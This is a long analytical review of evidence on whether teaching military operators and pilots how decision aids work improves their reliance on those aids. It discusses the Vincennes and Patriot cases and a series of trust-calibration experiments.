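The *Vincennes* shootdown shows that keeping a person in the decision does not always prevent a mistaken engagement, and the Patriot case shows that a certified crew obeying its orders can still kill its own side. The two cases can't show which service has the better policy, because nobody has counted how often each one's crews correctly held fire. The missions also differed, since Patriot was defending troops against missiles in a four-week war, while the *Vincennes* was fighting boats beside a civilian airport.

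It is also difficult to separate one cause from another using accident inquiries. The RAF inquiry lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and a working transponder alone would have prevented it. It would be misleading to single out either training or the criteria as the cause. Survey experiments on automation bias can vary one factor at a time, but they don't involve real missile engagements.

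### The reply from those who favour training

Supporters of training can accept nearly all of this history and draw a different lesson from it. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question and left out faults that its own testers knew about, so the history doesn't show that teaching crews how the system classified tracks would have failed to help.

The Army's critics largely agree. The British inquiry named the training as a contributory factor. The Defense Science Board's full report, in a passage Hawley quotes, calls for practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley wants training to use what he calls "tough cases" to build mental models instead of habits. He also thinks operators need to understand how the control algorithms determine what the system does, which is very close to the case for teaching rules.

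Such a course might have taught the crew that a friendly jet descending with a dead transponder could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and that the label depended on the flight path and might change within seconds. With a minute available, they could have watched the track a little longer or asked the neighbouring battery about returning aircraft. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and knowing the rules would not have removed that risk. Commanders could have reduced it by telling the crew how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was.

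The Army changed its training after 2003. Hawley reports that courses added incidents like those in Iraq and that instructors taught trainees to check the system's classifications by querying it. Yet similar incidents still occurred in later tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. This could mean that training has little effect, or that crews learned particular cases and not the rules behind them, which are supposed to help most in unrehearsed situations. The tests did not compare courses that teach cases with courses that teach rules.

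By 2017 the Army still had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. Whether a course on rules can work therefore depends partly on people other than the operators who take it. According to Hawley's 2007 review, before the Army would release new equipment, developers had to produce a plan for correcting its faults, and an independent evaluator monitored their progress. But when a test of new Patriot software showed that crews were badly prepared, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible for training, which did not have to reply.

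## Does knowing the rules improve reliance, or only trust?

Laboratory experiments come closer than the Patriot record to settling whether teaching the rules works. In several of them, researchers told only some participants how an aid works and recorded how much each group trusted the aid or followed its advice. To support teaching the rules, these experiments need to show that it makes reliance more appropriate, not just that it raises trust.

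### Ninety students and eighteen rules

The most direct test is a 2006 dissertation by Oduor. Ninety students played the mayor of San Francisco in a computer simulation and tried to make the population as healthy as possible without spending too much. A decision aid checked the city for problems every second and suggested remedies based on 18 rules. Each rule joined a condition to an action, as in this invented example: "if the hospitals have too few nurses, add a nursing school". The students could follow a suggestion or make their own changes.

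One group of students saw only the aid's suggestions. A second group also read the condition behind each suggestion, and a third saw that condition as a diagram of ovals and arrows beside the written suggestion. Half of each group had a reliable aid, which made good suggestions 75% of the time, and the other half had one that made them 25% of the time. Everyone could see a running count of the aid's errors.

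The students practised with an aid that was always right and then used their assigned aid for ten minutes. They rated five aspects of trust before and after those ten minutes. Almost all the ratings fell, as one would expect when a perfect aid starts making mistakes. These are the average changes on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | No rules shown | Rules in words | Rules as a diagram | Significant difference? |
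|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | −0.49 | −0.05 | −0.40 | Yes |
| Personal attachment | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.13 | Yes |
| Reliability | −0.67 | −0.38 | −0.42 | No |
| Technical competence | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.43 | No |
| Faith | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.24 | No |

(The last three rows average the dissertation's separate figures for the reliable and unreliable aids.)

Rules in words preserved the students' sense that they understood the aid. Oduor had expected the diagram to work better than words, but it instead preserved personal attachment, which means liking to use the aid and feeling a loss without it. Neither format significantly affected faith in the aid or how competent it seemed.

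The understandability rating measures only how well students felt they understood the aid. Nobody asked them to predict what it would suggest, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who read the rules had a better mental model of it. When students were asked how they would improve the aid's algorithm, half of the answers contained no suggestion, which Oduor thinks may mean that students had not fully understood it.

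The results for reliance are weaker still. Students who saw the diagram followed an average of 8.77 suggestions from the reliable aid and 5.94 from the unreliable one. The other two groups showed no significant difference between the aids. If understanding the rules improved reliance, the students who read them in words should have adjusted most, because they felt they understood the aid best.

Even the diagram result is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05. The test used about twice as many observations as there were students, apparently because each student played two sessions. Two sessions by the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

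The count of suggestions followed also measures only how often students accepted advice, not whether they accepted the good advice. A session usually offered about 24 suggestions, so the reliable aid would have made about 18 good ones. Students who followed fewer than nine left at least half of its good advice unused. The unreliable aid would have made about six good suggestions, and students followed about six, but the figures don't show whether they were the same six. Some students may have agreed with the aid by coincidence, since the experiment counted a suggestion as followed whenever the student's action matched it.

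Appropriate reliance was associated with better results. With the reliable aid, students who mostly followed it reached an average health score of 54.69, against 44.92 for those who mostly acted on their own. With the unreliable aid, the averages were 38.38 and 62.50, respectively. But these figures compare students by how they used the aid, not by whether they saw the rules, and good players may have been better at spotting a bad aid.

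The dissertation's abstract reports that showing the algorithm directly affected trust, whatever the format, and appears to claim an effect on performance as well. But the tables support an effect on only two of the five ratings, and a different format did best on each.

The students received no training in the rules. They saw a rule for up to 30 seconds beside the suggestion it had produced, which is closer to a local explanation than to a course. They did not study the 18 rules beforehand or work out when the rules would give bad results. The reliable and unreliable aids also used the same algorithm, so reading a rule may have done little to reveal a bad suggestion. The experiment is therefore a reason not to expect much from displaying rules to novices, but it did not test the effect of a course.

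### When a reason for errors becomes an excuse

An aid's errors can also lead people to reject its good advice, and explaining those errors clearly changes behaviour. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated detector's help. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more.

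The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the detector did not warrant them, so the increase does not count as a success. This makes the older findings on faults less convincing, because people's willingness to keep using a machine whose fault they understand looks like good calibration only if the machine is still useful. Otherwise, it is over-reliance.

The kind of explanation probably matters. Suppose a detector reports a soldier whenever it finds a human shape, and shadows sometimes have that shape. Operators who learn only that shadows can cause false reports have a reason to forgive every error. If they also learn to look for a low sun and a tree beside the supposed soldier, they can decide which reports to reject.

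### Predicting the aid without judging it

A stronger challenge comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which did measure whether people could predict the aid's output. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. Some could see the weights, and others saw only the model's estimate.

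People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates, but they were no better at judging when to follow it. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to teach pilots the weights of a threat-ranking aid, because the aid has the same form as the apartment model and prediction was supposed to be the main benefit. It suggests that following a calculation can distract people from the case in front of them. A person can check that every term is correct and that the terms add up to the total, but the estimate may still be badly wrong because the formula doesn't suit that apartment.

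A course that ends by testing whether pilots can predict the system's output could therefore produce pilots who pass and still accept bad advice. Predicting an output and deciding whether to believe it are separate skills, and trainees need practice at both. The apartment study doesn't show that practice at the second skill would fail, because its participants were not trained to look for cases that the formula handles badly.

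### A warning that cut reliance in half

Daly's (2002) US Air Force thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, used a more military task but did not test knowledge of the aid's rules. All 40 participants, who were Air Force graduate students and officer cadets, received the same training. They then played weapons directors on an AWACS radar aircraft, sending friendly aircraft against enemy ones. They could accept the aid's recommendations or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks.

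Before the final session, half of the participants read that an enemy attack on the system had made the recommendations about 15% less effective and reliable. The other half read that everything was working. In each group, some participants had a light workload and others handled about 2.5 times as many aircraft.

| | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, light workload | 4.72 | 82% |
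| No warning, heavy workload | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, light workload | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, heavy workload | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning roughly halved acceptance among people with a light workload, although it did not explain how the aid chose its recommendations. It was also false, because the equipment did not allow Daly to degrade the aid. Even if only 85% of the recommendations had been good, as the warning implied, someone who accepted 42% of them could have accepted at most half of the good ones. The thesis analysed trust and acceptance, not the quality of decisions, so it can't show how much harm rejecting good recommendations did. Participants may have replaced them with equally good decisions of their own.

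The two warned groups had similarly low trust in the aid, but the busy group accepted far more of its advice. Daly suggests that a heavy workload reduced participants' awareness of the situation and pushed them towards the faster automated method. It may also be sensible to accept advice that is probably still good when there is no time to direct every aircraft by hand. Either way, information that lowers trust won't necessarily change what a busy operator does, and the same could be true for a pilot who remembers a rule perfectly.

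### An overall picture and single cases

Training on rules gives operators a global explanation, and a display usually gives them local ones, so it would be useful to know whether the two work better together. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, combined global and local explanations in an online study with 196 people. Participants imagined choosing between AI systems that recognise handwritten digits. All saw accuracy percentages for one pair of systems. About half also saw a visual explanation for another pair, which showed a map of the whole dataset with uncertain cases marked, and some individual digits labelled certain or uncertain.

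People who saw the visual explanation trusted the more certain system more, rating it 2.91 on average, against 3.51 for the less certain one (lower numbers mean more trust). Newen and colleagues count this as trust calibration. But participants also trusted the more certain system more when they saw only percentages, so this didn't require a complicated explanation. The visual explanation did not significantly improve satisfaction or trust compared with percentages alone.

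The study doesn't show which kind of explanation helped, because the map and the individual digits always appeared together. When asked what had decided their rating, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual digits. Some participants found the map's background colours confusing. Participants judged which of two systems was better, which is a decision for people who buy equipment. They never had to accept or reject a system's answer to a particular case, as a pilot must when deciding whether to believe the system already installed.

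### Explaining the aid or describing the situation

Another approach is to tell people more about the situation instead of explaining the aid. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared this approach with explaining the aid in a study of 180 participants. Each participant commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided in ten cases whether to land a probe along a proposed path. All of them saw six charts of the path, showing measures such as heating and acceleration, and then the aid's recommendation. The aid was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

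One group got nothing more. A second got a sentence naming two or three charts as the reason for the recommendation. A third saw screens showing what the researchers call task context, which included satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. The last group got both.

Participants without any help made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Those given explanations, context or both were right about 80% of the time, with no significant differences among these three groups. People who had help still agreed with the aid in roughly 40% of the cases where it was wrong. These round figures imply that they accepted about 93% of its good advice, a pattern much like Pilot B's in the earlier example.

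That is a better result than many explanations have produced, possibly because of how the sentences were worded. When the aid was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation, so participants could find the mistake by looking at the charts. An explanation that cites only supporting evidence doesn't let people find mistakes this way.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduced over-reliance, because people who had only an explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the aid's answer. But that measure includes switches to correct answers, which are improvements. They also state that context helped people identify the conditions in which the aid failed, but they report no measure of this. Data for two of the four groups came from earlier experiments, so unknown differences between the groups may have affected the comparison.

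In one of the earlier experiments, reported in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh gave 90 people the same task with an aid that was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people without context usually made the same choice as the aid 60% to 85% of the time, and people with context 80% to 95%. Since the aid was always right, those with context were better at the task. The experiment can't show whether they would have rejected bad advice, because the aid never gave any.

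This offers an alternative to teaching rules. An operator who judges the situation well can notice that a recommendation is wrong without knowing how the aid produced it. For pilots, this would mean more practice at identifying aircraft, or better access to flight plans and radio reports.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used similar names for different interventions. Most displayed a rule, a weight or a reason and then measured what people did, without giving them time to practise with it. But in the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults in training were much less likely to overlook the first fault it missed in the test. People may need that kind of experience before knowledge of a rule changes their behaviour.

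Most participants were also novices. A student who doesn't know whether a nursing school improves a city's health can't tell that a rule recommending one is bad. Fighter pilots know enough about aircraft to notice when a condition in a rule makes no sense, and the pilots who tested a classification aid did best when they could see its sensor values. But experts may also be in the habit of relying on automation. Oduor cites research by Riley in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, because the students were more confident in themselves and trusted the machine less. Results from students might therefore understate the risk of over-reliance among pilots.

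Another difference is whether people had evidence that the aid had not used. In a hypothetical example, an aid flags every fast, close contact and ignores transponder replies. It raises 100 flags over open sea, 80 of them for hostile aircraft, and 100 near an airway, 5 of them for hostile aircraft. Of the 115 harmless aircraft it flags, 105 send a valid civil or friendly reply, while none of the hostile aircraft do.

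A pilot who has learned only to predict the flags can predict all 200, but if that makes the pilot trust the aid and accept every flag, the pilot is right 85 times. A pilot who knows the aid's record in each place accepts the flags over the sea, rejects those near the airway, and is right 175 times. A pilot who knows that the aid does not use replies can use them as a separate check. If this pilot accepts a flag only when the contact is silent, the pilot is right 190 times, and the 10 mistakes are harmless aircraft that did not reply.

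Pilots benefit here from learning that the rule leaves out the reply, not from learning that it uses speed and distance. A pilot who wrongly believes that the aid has already considered the reply may see a valid one and still accept the flag, assuming the aid had good reason to discount it. Studies that show people what went into a calculation but not what the designers left out can easily miss this benefit.

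Having separate evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Daly describes a study by Conejo and Wickens in which pilots were very likely to choose the wrong target when an unreliable cue pointed to it, even though they knew the true target and could see it on the display. Daly also describes another command-and-control experiment, by Fields, in which participants could contact a source to verify suspicious information. Some said they were too busy or had forgotten they could. A course would have to make checking a habit, and the check would have to be quick.

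### The version of the claim that survives

Little evidence supports the broad claim that people rely on an aid more appropriately once they know its rules. Showing students an aid's rules made them feel that they understood it but did not clearly improve how they used it. Knowing why an aid might err increased people's reliance on bad aids as well as good ones. Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its large errors.

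Knowing a rule may still improve reliance if operators learn from it what evidence the aid ignores and when its advice will be wrong, and if they can check both in the time available. Two experiments support this indirectly, though neither taught people a rule. In the Mars experiment, the explanations pointed to charts that exposed the aid's mistakes. In the other, staged failures made people check more.

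Operators may not need to learn the rule itself, since an instructor can list an aid's known weaknesses in a minute. Teaching the full rule is worth the extra time only if it helps operators predict failures that are not on the list.

An air force could test this by giving three groups of pilots different courses on the same aid. The first group would learn the full rule and practise working out where it fails. The second would learn only what evidence the aid ignores and its known failures, and the third would learn its error rate in each situation. All three would then judge the same mixture of good and bad recommendations, including some from a kind of failure that no course had mentioned. If the first group did not reject more of the bad advice in those unfamiliar cases than the other groups, there would be little reason to teach pilots the rule's weights.

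## Do the findings hold for trained pilots on combat missions?

Fighter pilots know far more about aircraft than the students in most of these experiments. They also have less time to decide, must fly an aircraft while deciding, and may die if they are wrong. We found no trial in which researchers taught operational fighter pilots an aid's parameters and compared their reliance on the aid with a control group's. The evidence on aircrew comes from studies of related questions, such as whether pilots can tell a good drone from a bad one and whether explanations help them when they are busy.

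### Can experts keep their trust specific?

A pilot who directs several drones might lose trust in all of them when one fails, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect by Lyons, Mator and others. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario they watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included one unreliable drone, so each pilot saw 4 unreliable drones and 20 reliable ones.

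The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. This is the specificity of trust that Lee and See recommend. But a study of 13 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons himself warns against relying on it alone. No novices flew the same scenarios, so the study can't show that expertise explains the result. In addition, the pilots' job was to look for misbehaving drones, whereas an aid that mislabels a distant contact may give no sign of the error.

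Half of the 28 participants in Scielzo and Lin's study of uncrewed wingmen were military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and the other half had almost no flying experience. They used an F-16 simulator to direct four wingmen against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each radar source was a real target and not a decoy. Under the rules of engagement, confidence above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

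Everyone in this experiment therefore worked with a rule and its parameter, an 80% threshold. They could not tell from the threshold when the score itself was misleading, but they could check the score by opening the individual wingmen's sensor readings.

Participants' trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in missions that began with bad advice. They also followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in the missions that began with good advice. However, unlike many pilots in combat, they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

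Scielzo and Lin found that the first few recommendations set the level of trust, which did not change significantly when accuracy changed later in the mission. If pilots behave this way in combat, and an aid works well on three targets but is jammed on the fourth, they will still trust it. The finding is uncertain, though, because the paper's table doesn't match its text on when the advice was good in two of the four missions. In the table, one of the missions counted as good had only bad advice.

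The paper reports performance for all 28 people together, so it doesn't show whether pilots rejected bad advice more often than novices did. Pilots were more inclined than novices to trust technology in general, scoring 3.96 out of 5 on a questionnaire against 3.58. This fits Riley's earlier finding that pilots relied on automation more than students did. But the pilots were about 17 years older on average, and age may explain some of the difference.

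### When a little knowledge makes things worse

Pilots also bring general beliefs about AI to a course. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) presents a theory of how background knowledge about AI affects people's reliance on it in national security decisions. Horowitz and Kahn tested the theory on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task with a human or AI decision aid.

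Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to algorithms. Automation bias was higher among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew almost nothing, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their own competence.

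This doesn't show that a short course would cause the bias. The researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and probably in other ways too. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing that a particular aid gives identification a weight of 0.1. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a one-hour briefing that leaves pilots feeling well informed. An instructor could check for this by asking trainees how sure they are of each prediction about the aid, then comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

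Researchers ran a similar experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military. Cadets also differ from the public in age, education and choice of career, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their training.

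### Checking advice with other work to do

People can judge advice well when they have time to look at it. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 adults direct drones searching for survivors of an imaginary tornado in Houston. Eleven had served in the military, but only five had flown a drone or operated its sensors. The system suggested routes, and its advice alternated between good and poor every three minutes. The researchers did not tell participants that the quality would vary.

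Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before responding. Of the advice they read, they accepted 71% of the good and 26% of the poor. If the poor advice they did not accept counts as rejected, their rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection add up to 145%. Guessing would give 100%, and Pilot B in the earlier example scored 155%.

These people had not learned any rule. They could see on a map that a poor route led through smoke or out of the search area, so they could check a route quickly using evidence they understood. A pilot looking at a distant radar contact rarely has such a clear picture.

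Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so often because they were not very busy. In half the missions, participants had eight drones instead of four and about twice the area to search. They found 83% of survivors in these missions, versus 91% in the easier ones, but their trust and responses to advice did not change. The experiment therefore may not have reached the workload at which people stop checking. In Daly's experiment, by contrast, busy participants accepted much more of the advice they had been told to distrust.

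First impressions mattered here too, as participants rejected more good routes in missions that began with poor ones. Instructors who stage an aid's failures should therefore vary the timing of those failures.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave aircrew a heavier workload. Twenty-four US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated their workload and either took over a task or offered to. One version of the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and another left most of this out.

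The fuller display increased workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. Aviators also understood the situation better with the simpler display. The explanations did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098) or aviators' ratings of how well they understood the automation. By contrast, the fighter pilots classified targets best when they could see sensor values, although they also reported slightly more work.

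Whether the software asked before taking over a task had a clearer effect on the combined measure of trust. But when the measures were tested separately, the only significant difference was in how long aviators watched the fuel task after the software took it over.

Vogl and colleagues recommend simple displays for demanding phases of flight, with explanations kept for training, rehearsal or moments when the pilot asks for them. This lends some support to teaching the rules on the ground, but the researchers inferred their recommendation from what went wrong on the display and did not test a course. Their automation also took over routine tasks and did not advise on whom to shoot.

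### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme studied trust during flight. Its AI agents fly dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft) while the pilot on board manages the wider mission. The pilot can take back control, so leaving the agent in charge is a form of reliance, as it is with the F-16's collision avoidance system.

According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The Iowa laboratory used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. The AI generated control inputs, and a safety pilot carried them out. The test pilot could therefore experience the AI's manoeuvres in a real aircraft without the AI controlling it directly.

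Pilots can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so the researchers looked for signs of trust in what pilots did. *Automating Flight Control* reports that they recorded where the pilot's head and eyes pointed. DARPA was also looking at a measure used for self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested objective, real-time measures of trust with nine pilots in nine live-flight combat scenarios. The pilots did a mission-management task while monitoring the agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers measured whether pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload as indicators of trust, and validated these against conventional questionnaires.

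A pilot who rarely checks the agent may have good reason to trust it, may trust it too much, or may be too busy to look. Suppose one pilot checks the agent 25% of the time throughout a flight. Another checks 10% of the time in level flight and 40% in steep dives, where the agent is less reliable. If the flight is half level and half diving, both average 25%, but only the second adjusts to the agent's reliability. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still had to be sorted into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. To do this, researchers also need to know how reliable the agent was at each moment.

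A later experiment, partly funded by the same programme, tested an "attention calibration system" meant to improve how pilots divide their attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres, while simulated agents appeared to control the aircraft. Pilots performed their other tasks better with the system than without it, and they had a lower workload and higher trust.

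It is encouraging that this worked in real flight. But the extra trust may not have been warranted, and pilots could perform better on other tasks while missing more of the agent's mistakes. The programme's published trust results show that researchers can record pilots' behaviour during violent manoeuvres, but not that knowing how an agent works leads pilots to take over at the right times.

Even these flights had a safety pilot and no real enemy. Raeth and Reising included danger in their model of pilot trust, but fully testing it would be unethical. The *Vincennes* crew apparently misread a correct altitude under stress, which suggests that people may fail in combat at tasks they can do easily in training.

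### How aircrew learn about new systems now

A course on rules would also have to fit into the training that aircrew get. Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*, interviewed more than two dozen US Navy and Marine pilots, most of whom had over 1,000 flight hours. Pilots said they lost trust when a system did something unexpected. With more experience, they often found that the system had surprised them because they had not fully understood how it worked or what its limits were.

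This supports teaching both. However, the evidence is pilots' memories of their own trust, and the interviews did not test whether pilots made better decisions once they understood the system.

All the interviewees thought training on updates was inadequate. Pilots usually get a slide deck or similar document to read on their own. The material can run to thousands of pages, and much of it is classified, which limits where they can read it. In the worst case, they discover a change while flying, which they call "adventure" learning.

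Simulators don't solve this problem, because they often get new software many months after the aircraft do, sometimes 6 to 12. Aircraft in the same fleet may also have different versions. A pilot could therefore practise with one threat threshold and fly with another, even in a squadron that retrains its pilots after every update.

Search (2026) was the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of the new uncrewed wingmen. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, he says that the Air Force has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for them, but that no guidance teaches operators to judge whether an unexpected action is clever or a fault. On the first live flight with the wingmen's shared control software, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and he had to send it to a planned heading.

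Search proposes a manual organised by task, with maps from simulator trials showing how reliable the software is at each one. The manual would also account for how much attention the operator can spare. For example, a task would count as harder for the software if a pilot intercepting an enemy could give it a command only once every five minutes. This resembles the argument for teaching operators where an aid fails, but Search argues from flight-test experience and has not tested such a manual. ITEC's *Training Trust* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, similarly favours practice with an AI system's behaviour over static explanation, but presents no data.

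### The nearest thing to a direct trial

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained military aircrew, compared them with a control group and measured whether they judged a machine's proposals correctly. The 40 participants, recruited in France, had an average age of about 24. They flew a low-level route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target and described its position relative to a landmark. Half of the descriptions were wrong. The aircrew had up to 10 seconds to compare each description with an image and decide whether it was correct.

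After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at a computer judging 160 more proposals. After each answer they saw whether they had been right, with a compass to help them understand the image. The other 22 went home. Everyone flew again the next day:

| | Errors, first flight | Errors, next day | Response time, first flight | Response time, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
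| Not trained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

Before training, both groups did about as well as chance. Because half of the proposals were wrong, the error rates also give the sum of the correct acceptance and correct rejection rates, which would be 100% for guessing. This sum rose from 104% to 150% in the trained group and from 98% to 114% in the other group. The trained group's appropriate reliance improved a lot for 45 minutes of work, and the group also became faster.

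But Hurault and colleagues taught aircrew to read the image, not how the drone produced its proposals, so the result supports training people to judge the situation for themselves, as in the Mars experiment. The drone's errors also followed no rule that a trainee could have learned. The test came only a day after training and used the same kind of problem, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts or helps with unfamiliar failures. Even the trained group needed six seconds on average, which is too long for a pilot who has only four seconds.

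The same design could test a course on rules, but it would need many pilots. Suppose error rates vary between pilots with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, roughly as they did in France, and one course reduces errors by 10 points more than another. Researchers would need about 36 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing three courses, as proposed earlier, would therefore take more than 100 pilots. Giving each pilot 40 decisions instead of 10 would reduce that number, because a score based on 10 decisions depends a lot on luck.

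## What can operators be taught about a learned model?

Many newer military aids have no written decision rules that a course could teach. In an April 2026 report, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts these aids with older weapons like Aegis and Patriot, which run on "deterministic IF-THEN codes". In the older systems, the same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. Nobody writes the decision rules of a learned system, and its performance can drop without warning when conditions differ from those in its training data.

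A trained neural network is usually as repeatable as an if-then rule, but tracing its calculation explains very little. A small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 5,569 parameters, and large ones have billions. In the threat-ranking aid described earlier, pilots could see from the weight of 0.1 on identification that a civil reply could change the score by at most 0.1. No single parameter in a network sets a limit like that. The reply might matter a lot for a slow contact and hardly at all for a fast one, and that effect would come from thousands of parameters together, so a pilot would learn nothing useful by memorising them.

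Instructors therefore have to teach something other than the parameters. Each of the available substitutes can mislead in its own way.

### A simple rule set that imitates the model

Engineers can run a learned model on thousands of contacts, record its outputs and fit a short set of rules that reproduces them as closely as possible. Pilots then learn these rules as an approximation of the model. For example, the fitted rule might be "the aid flags anything within 40 miles that closes at more than 600 knots", and it might match the model on 95 of 100 test contacts.

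A pilot who relies on this rule will predict the model wrongly on the other 5 contacts, and the figure of 95 doesn't show which contacts those are or whether they matter. Suppose the model is right about whether to flag a contact as hostile in 92 of the 100 cases. If the 5 mismatches are all among the model's 8 errors, the rule is right 97 times, and the air force would do better to use it instead of the model. If they are all among the model's correct answers, the rule is right only 87 times, and a pilot who treats every surprise as a malfunction will reject 5 good recommendations.

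How often the rule matches the model depends on the mix of contacts, as an aid's overall reliability does. If the 5 mismatches were the only crossing aircraft in the test, and an enemy sends 40 of the next 100 on crossing courses, the rule will match the model on only 60. Engineers can add rules until the match is nearly perfect, but the set soon becomes too long to learn. Teaching pilots the short rule along with the mismatches found in testing would help more, although it would not cover mismatches that testing missed.

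### Lessons on when to use the model

Pilots may not need to know how a model works if they know when it outperforms them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a course built on this idea. The course teaches rules that describe situations in which a person should use the model's answer or ignore it.

The researchers first recorded how people did a task alone and how they used the model when they had it. An algorithm then arranged the cases so that similar ones lay close together, and searched for clusters where people's habits lost them the most correct answers. A language model wrote a description of each cluster, and the algorithm looked for cases that the description wrongly included or left out. In one example, the first description of a set of night-time highway images omitted the fact that the roads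 were empty. The description improved after the algorithm supplied a busy city street as a counterexample.

Each lesson began with one case from a cluster. Trainees answered it, learned whether they and the model had been right, and then saw the description, the advice to use or ignore the model, and more examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on people who had to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each judged 20 images:

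| | Correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Practice and feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Full lessons, plus advice beside each image | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Advice beside each image, no lessons | 81.4% | 8.7 |

Only the full lessons produced a significant improvement over the model alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). This is direct evidence that people can learn to use a learned model better without knowing anything about its parameters. Trainees also became faster, which would matter in a cockpit. Repeating the advice on the display did not help further.

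Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task, because practice with feedback did not help significantly. But the full lessons beat practice by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the descriptions may have contributed little.

The course had no effect on scores in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. The researchers suggest that people had less to gain from knowing when to ignore the model because it was much better at this task than they were (72.9% against 52.8%). Some of its explanations also included expressions of uncertainty, which may have already warned people.

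The method can mislead trainees when a description fits its cluster badly or when a cluster contains cases that call for the opposite advice. A condition is also useless if people can't observe it before deciding. Everyone in the traffic-light experiment read that the model was 62% accurate on images with one to four lights and 86% accurate on images with none, but their task was to determine whether there was a light.

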